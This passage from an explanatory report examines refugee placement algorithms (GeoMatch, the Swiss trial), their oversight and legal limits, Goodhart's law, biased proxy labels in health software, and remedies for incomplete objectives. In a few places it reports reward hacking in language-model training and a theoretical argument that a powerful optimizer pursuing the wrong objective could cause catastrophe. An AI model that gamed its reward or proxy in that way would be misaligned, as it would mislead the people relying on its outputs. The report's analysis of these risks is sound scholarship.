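The order of the steps makes this worse. GeoMatch produces its suggestions after the interview, so refugees don't hear them while talking to the person who could argue for another region. Staff see the software's three regions before writing down their own, which may make it harder to think of alternatives. The Immigration Policy Lab (2021) promoted GeoMatch as a complement to placement officers' expertise and also promised to help migrants make informed decisions, but the Dutch procedure does little to help them do so.

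Utrecht University's statement that human oversight "is eliminated altogether" goes too far, since staff can add regions and an official makes the final choice. The value of this oversight depends on how often they depart from the software's suggestions, and why. Alajak and colleagues worked only from documents, without interviewing staff or refugees, and acknowledge that refugees' voices are missing from their study. Individual staff may explain more or less than their instructions require.

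Even a well-informed officer would struggle to explain some placements. Suppose a refugee asks why she is going to Drenthe when her chance of work was higher in Utrecht. The reason might be that the software predicts that people arriving in the spring would gain more from the places in Utrecht. She can correct a mistake in her own work history, but she can't dispute the needs of future arrivals simulated from past records. An explanation that covered only her own data would leave out the reason she wasn't placed in Utrecht.

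A useful explanation would give a refugee her predicted chance in each region, the facts about her that mattered most, and how scarce the places in each region were. Before the final decision, an officer could then ask her whether the software had missed anything, such as a job offer or a sick relative. Many such errors would be easy to fix at that stage.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation offers some protection. It restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, and gives people a right to meaningful information about how such decisions work. COA can reply that an official makes the decision. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can count as an automated decision if whoever uses the score relies on it heavily. The acceptance rates that Schot requested may therefore matter legally, because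 if officials almost always choose one of GeoMatch's three regions, it is harder to argue that the software only advises them.

Dutch administrative law also requires authorities to give sound reasons for their formal decisions, and normally allows the people affected to object. An algorithm's recommendation would be a weak reason, particularly if the official couldn't see how the algorithm had produced it.

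The EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the part an AI system played in a decision that seriously affects a person. The right covers only the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and the main duties for those uses start in December 2027. The list includes software that helps officials examine asylum applications or decide who is eligible for essential public services. It doesn't mention choosing where someone with a residence permit will live, so it is unclear whether GeoMatch would qualify. A government could grant refugees this right without waiting for a court to decide.

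Alajak and colleagues want COA to reconsider using GeoMatch until it has dealt with these problems. Until then, they would allow it only as voluntary guidance with a full explanation, much like the tool the developers first proposed for economic immigrants in Canada. Voluntary guidance would suit refugees who are free to choose where they live. But under fixed quotas, someone still has to decide who gets the last place in a popular region. Dropping the software would return that decision to staff, whose reasons may be no easier to examine.

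Neither COA nor the developers appear to have published a detailed reply. COA's documents present the tool as more objective than staff intuition and as a way to build trust with municipalities. The project plan named Statistics Netherlands, Deloitte and the developers as partners, but not the municipalities, the Dutch Refugee Council or refugees. According to Utrecht University, COA still intends to introduce GeoMatch on a large scale.

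A change in the law could prevent that. VNG (2025), the association of Dutch municipalities, reported that the government planned to abolish the municipalities' duty to house a set number of refugees and to end COA's role in linking refugees to municipalities. The date of the change depended on a separate housing law and was still unknown. Under the plan, the municipality where a refugee registered after leaving COA's accommodation would become responsible for their integration.

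## When maximizing an incomplete objective does harm

Every placement tool maximizes an objective that leaves out part of what makes a life good. Doing so can still make people better off, because an objective such as employment often brings other benefits. But it can also make them worse off, even if every prediction is accurate. Researchers who study AI systems have worked out conditions under which maximizing an incomplete objective does harm, though they mostly had in mind systems with much more freedom to act than one that assigns families to cantons.

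### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later identified four ways this can happen. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarize them. The placement examples here, except the winner's curse, are hypothetical.

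| Type | How the proxy fails | Example in placement |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy matches the goal imperfectly, so the highest scores are partly error | The winner's curse |
| Extremal | Optimization leads to situations unlike those in which the proxy worked | A tool sends hundreds of people from one country to a town where only a few had lived |
| Causal | The proxy goes along with the goal but doesn't bring it about | Healthy people find work early, but an early job doesn't make a sick person healthy |
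| Adversarial | People manipulate the proxy | An agency arranges jobs that last just past day 90 |

The harm from maximizing a proxy depends partly on how often the proxy has very large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that if such errors are common enough, optimizing the proxy further becomes useless or even harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies the result to general-purpose AI.

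The Swiss tool's prediction errors are limited because it chooses among only 26 cantons and a predicted chance of work can't be wrong by more than 100 percentage points. It is harder to limit how far having a job can differ from having a good life. A town with plenty of jobs but no dialysis clinic could be disastrous for a kidney patient.

The same problem affects the training of language models. Developers can't measure directly whether an answer is good, so they train the model to earn a high score from a proxy. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), high scores go along with real quality early in training, but the proxy breaks down once the model produces answers unlike those it was built on. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes such a score as a mixture:

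r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here q is true quality, s is something irrelevant that also raises the score, and α is the weight on quality. Suppose a tool scores towns this way, with α at 0.5, q measuring how good a town is for a family, and s measuring how many short-term jobs it has. Town A has a q of 0.6 and an s of 0.4, so it scores 0.5. Town B has a q of 0.4 and an s of 0.8, so it scores 0.6, and the tool sends the family there. Choosing by coin toss would give an average quality of 0.5, but the tool's choice gives 0.4. The score could still be a fairly good guide to quality across all the towns in the data.

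### A model with limited resources

The proxies in these examples contain errors, but *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) showed that an objective without errors can still do harm if it leaves things out. In the paper's model, people value several attributes of the world, but the optimizer's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so getting more of one attribute eventually means having less of another.

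Their example is a social media feed. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the community's wellbeing. Total welfare is the sum of the four, and the resource limit is

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

where each letter is the level of one attribute. Squaring makes each further increase in an attribute more expensive than the last. The designers can measure wellbeing and diversity only with difficulty, so they tell the software to maximize revenue plus engagement. The table follows one possible path, with an invented starting point and a minimum of zero for each attribute.

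| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Wellbeing | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

Maximizing the incomplete objective works well at first because revenue and engagement are low and easy to raise. Past the middle row, each gain in revenue and engagement is smaller than the loss it causes in diversity and wellbeing. The objective keeps rising, from 2 to 10 to 14.1, so designers who watched only that number would see steady improvement.

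Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimizer settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Welfare can fall as far as one likes under two conditions. Going far enough in any direction must be either impossible or bad for people, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns are enough to meet the first condition, given some technical assumptions. The relevant quantity is

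sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

which is the extra welfare (U) from a little more of attribute i, divided by the extra resources (C) it uses. In the feed, this is 1 ÷ 2sᵢ. At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and 0.07 for diversity, so shifting resources to revenue helps. Partway along, both are 0.1 and there is nothing left to gain.

### Do the conditions hold for placement?

Placement objectives are incomplete and can stay the same for years. Bansak and colleagues kept the same target, model type and constraints throughout the Swiss trial. The other conditions describe placement much less well.

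Unlike the feed's software, which can replace varied posts with clickbait, a placement tool can't change what each canton offers. Quotas also fix how many people go to each canton, so maximizing employment can't reduce the total of a benefit that a canton gives everyone equally, such as clean air. It can reduce the total of a benefit that differs between people, for instance by giving a patient's place near a clinic to someone healthy.

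An optimizer much more powerful than a placement algorithm could do far more harm by pursuing the wrong objective. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) compare an untrained robot, which falls over and lies there harmlessly, with a superintelligent robot that might make the world uninhabitable by pursuing an objective unrelated to what people want. They prove that, under certain conditions, a capable enough system will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they value.

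SEM's ordinary procedure for placing refugees in Swiss cantons is already close to random. A tool that optimized an irrelevant objective, such as matching refugees to cantons by the spelling of their surnames, would leave them about as well off on average, because the same number of people would fill the same slots. To do worse than random overall, a tool would need an objective that tends to send people where they are worse off.

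The software often does not place the people with the most to lose. It places only free cases, which excludes patients who need a particular hospital. This protects those patients only if officials know about their illness.

Giving the optimizer more freedom would weaken these protections. Bansak and colleagues expect a less constrained tool to do better, and they call Switzerland's cantons a coarse unit, since a tool could recommend towns instead. Recommending towns might well raise employment further, but it would also widen the range of possible harm, because some villages lack the doctors and public transport that every canton has.

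The model applies better to the organizations around the software. A caseworker who spends an hour finding someone a warehouse job can't use that hour to arrange a medical appointment or a school place. If a government grades agencies on refugees' employment at 90 days, a well-run agency may shift staff time towards quick jobs until all its other work suffers. Denmark's work-first reform shifted refugees' time in a similar way, from language classes to on-the-job training.

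### Health costs as a proxy for health needs

A proxy can also fail one group while doing well on the usual tests. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that helped American health systems choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools were applied to about 200 million people a year. The software was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

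The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software automatically selected anyone above the 97th percentile of predicted cost. At that threshold, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and White patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

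The software predicted costs accurately for both groups and did not use race. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to likely reasons such as transport, competing demands from work, discrimination and distrust of doctors. Predicting costs more accurately would not have helped, because costs understated Black patients' needs.

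To see how much the choice of label (the outcome a model learns to predict) mattered, the team trained three new models in the same way. The table describes the patients each model ranked in the top 3%.

| Label | Black share of the group | Share of everyone's costs | Share of everyone's active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
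| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three models predicted every outcome reasonably well, so a developer could have defended any of them on accuracy. But changing the outcome a model was trained to predict almost doubled the Black share of the patients given the highest priority for help.

The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the same data and training method. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The index may still miss some need, because the records include only diagnosed conditions, and people who struggle to get care may go undiagnosed.

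Doctors corrected little of the bias, although they could see patients' records and had a say in who joined the programme. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if enrolment had depended only on the score. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have raised their share to 26.9%. A placement officer who knows much less about each person is unlikely to do better.

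New York's insurance and health regulators responded in October 2019 by asking UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sells the software, to show that it was not discriminatory or stop using it. Optum had been working with the researchers on a better label for a future version. In early 2023, *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) still included the software, ImpactPro, among tools in use, and the project's website gives the software's target as health costs. The entry cites the 2019 study, so it doesn't show whether Optum has changed the label since.

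Placement tools could have a similar bias. If employers everywhere discriminated against one group of refugees, accurate predictions would show that the group would gain little from placement in any canton, so the optimizer would give the most sought-after slots to others.

### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues argue that problems like these affect a whole class of systems, which they call predictive optimization. These systems use machine learning to predict a person's future and guide a decision about that person. Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, papers and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and examined eight in detail, including COMPAS, a risk score that helps decide whom to release before trial in the United States. They found at least partial evidence of the same seven flaws in all eight.

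Placement tools were not among the eight, but they fit the definition. The table applies the critique to them.

| Flaw | Wang and colleagues' example | Refugee placement |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student may be likely to drop out because of a planned move, so extra teaching won't help | Tools predict each person's result in each place, and the Swiss trial measured the effect of using them |
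| The target isn't what matters | Arrests stand in for crimes | Work stands in for a good life |
| Conditions change | Some courts use a risk tool where violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in its training data | The Swiss models learned from a labour market without a pandemic |
| Lives are hard to predict | A model with two facts about each defendant nearly matched COMPAS, which had access to 137 | The Swiss register leaves out education and work history |
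| Errors differ between groups | COMPAS's false alarms were unevenly spread between groups | Predictions are probably worse for groups with few past arrivals |
| People can't contest the result | Defendants can't correct the data COMPAS uses about them | Dutch staff don't see why GeoMatch chose a region |
| People adapt to the measure | A proposed transplant score would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed younger | Refugees can't easily change their age or nationality, but agencies can chase early jobs |

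Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems should count as illegitimate until their developers justify them, and they offer 27 questions for developers to answer. They ask for a stronger justification when, as in refugee placement, a government makes the decision, the person has no alternative and the consequences are serious.

In the 2024 journal version, Wang and colleagues argue that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms", meaning it doesn't deliver what its developers promise. The Swiss trial is evidence against that for at least one tool, since the tool's developers promised more employment and it seems to have produced some. The trial also largely resolves the objection that predicting an outcome is different from improving it, a subject all four critics returned to in a working paper with Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025). The trial doesn't resolve the objections about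 the target, fairness between groups or the right to contest a decision.

Johnson and Zhang defend predictive tools by arguing that the alternative, bureaucratic rules, also has flaws: such rules often have vague goals, use crude categories and go untested. Wang and colleagues reply that officials could test these rules and that simple formulas can often match machine learning.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues make a different defence, that many decisions require only a good prediction. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know only whether it will rain, because the umbrella doesn't affect the weather. This defence doesn't apply to refugee placement, because the placement affects the outcome being predicted.

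Johnson and Zhang's argument applies well to Switzerland. SEM's ordinary procedure also has an objective, which is to spread people evenly across the cantons. It gives little weight to refugees' wishes and none to their chances of finding work. The procedure can seem neutral only because nobody has written its objective as a formula to maximize.

It also resembles one of the alternatives that Wang and colleagues recommend, a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. The Swiss trial in effect tested the algorithm against such a lottery, and refugees in the lottery worked fewer months. A lottery gives everyone the same chance of a good canton, a merit that employment records don't capture. But choosing one for placement probably means somewhat less work for refugees.

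The reply is weaker in the United States and the Netherlands, where staff already considered families' needs and no published trial shows whether the software does better.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A better label | Records of an outcome closer to the real goal, for many past refugees | The new label may understate the same people's needs |
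| Several objectives | Data on each outcome and an agreed weight for it | Anything still left out counts for nothing |
| Minimum standards | A list of essential needs, and data on who has them | Needs that nobody listed have no protection |
| Limits on departure from past practice | A past practice that was reasonably safe | It preserves old faults and gives up some gains |
| Scheduled revision | Measurements of the omitted outcomes, and authority to change the objective | Harm can build up before the results arrive |

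Choosing a better label is the simplest change when the data for it already exist, as they did for ImpactPro. Adding objectives also helps, but in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's feed example, maximizing any two of the four attributes eventually lowers welfare. Extra objectives also add work in refugee placement, because each requires its own predictions for every town.

A minimum standard keeps an omitted attribute from falling far enough to do serious harm. If neither diversity nor wellbeing in the feed can go below 4, the software stops with revenue and engagement at about 5.8 each. Total welfare is then 19.7, close to the best possible 20, compared with 14.1 without the minimums. The designers don't need to know exactly how much diversity is worth, only that very little of it would be bad. Placement software can also reverse the roles, with refugees' wishes as the objective and employment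 as the minimum.

A stricter approach keeps every omitted attribute at its original level. Any gain in the objective then raises welfare, but no gain may be possible. In the feed example, holding diversity and wellbeing at 7 leaves no resources for anything else, so welfare stays at 16.

Limiting how far a tool can depart from past practice is less rigid and doesn't require a list of what to protect. Marklund and colleagues show that restricting an optimizer's capabilities by the right amount can avoid catastrophe and still produce valuable results. A placement tool could, for example, draw three open cantons at random and recommend the one where the refugee has the best chance of work. If all 26 cantons were the same size, that canton would rank about seventh for the refugee on average, compared with thirteenth or fourteenth under random placement. The tool would be at most three times as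 likely as random placement to choose any given canton for that person, so the chance of exposure to an unsuspected danger there would at most triple, whereas an unrestricted optimizer could send everyone of a certain type there.

This limit makes sense only if past practice was tolerable. Copying the old pattern of American placements would also repeat the mistakes that left some families without an interpreter.

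Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to keep changing the objective. At each review, the designers choose the attributes that would add most to welfare for the resources they use, and let the software improve those until the next review. In the feed, they would start with revenue and engagement and stop once all four attributes reached 5. This method reliably improves welfare if the software doesn't waste resources and changes the world little between reviews. If the software can waste resources freely, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to turn it off at once.

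Placement results arrive slowly. The first refugees in the Swiss trial completed their three years in January 2023, less than six months before the trial's placements ended. Bansak and colleagues recommend that future trials consider several objectives and use outcomes available sooner, which would allow earlier revision.

Retraining a model updates its predictions but doesn't change its target, so it can't fix an incomplete target. Employment records alone wouldn't show that refugees were working more but living farther from their friends or going without treatment. To tell whether the target needed changing, SEM would have to ask refugees or link placements to health and housing records.
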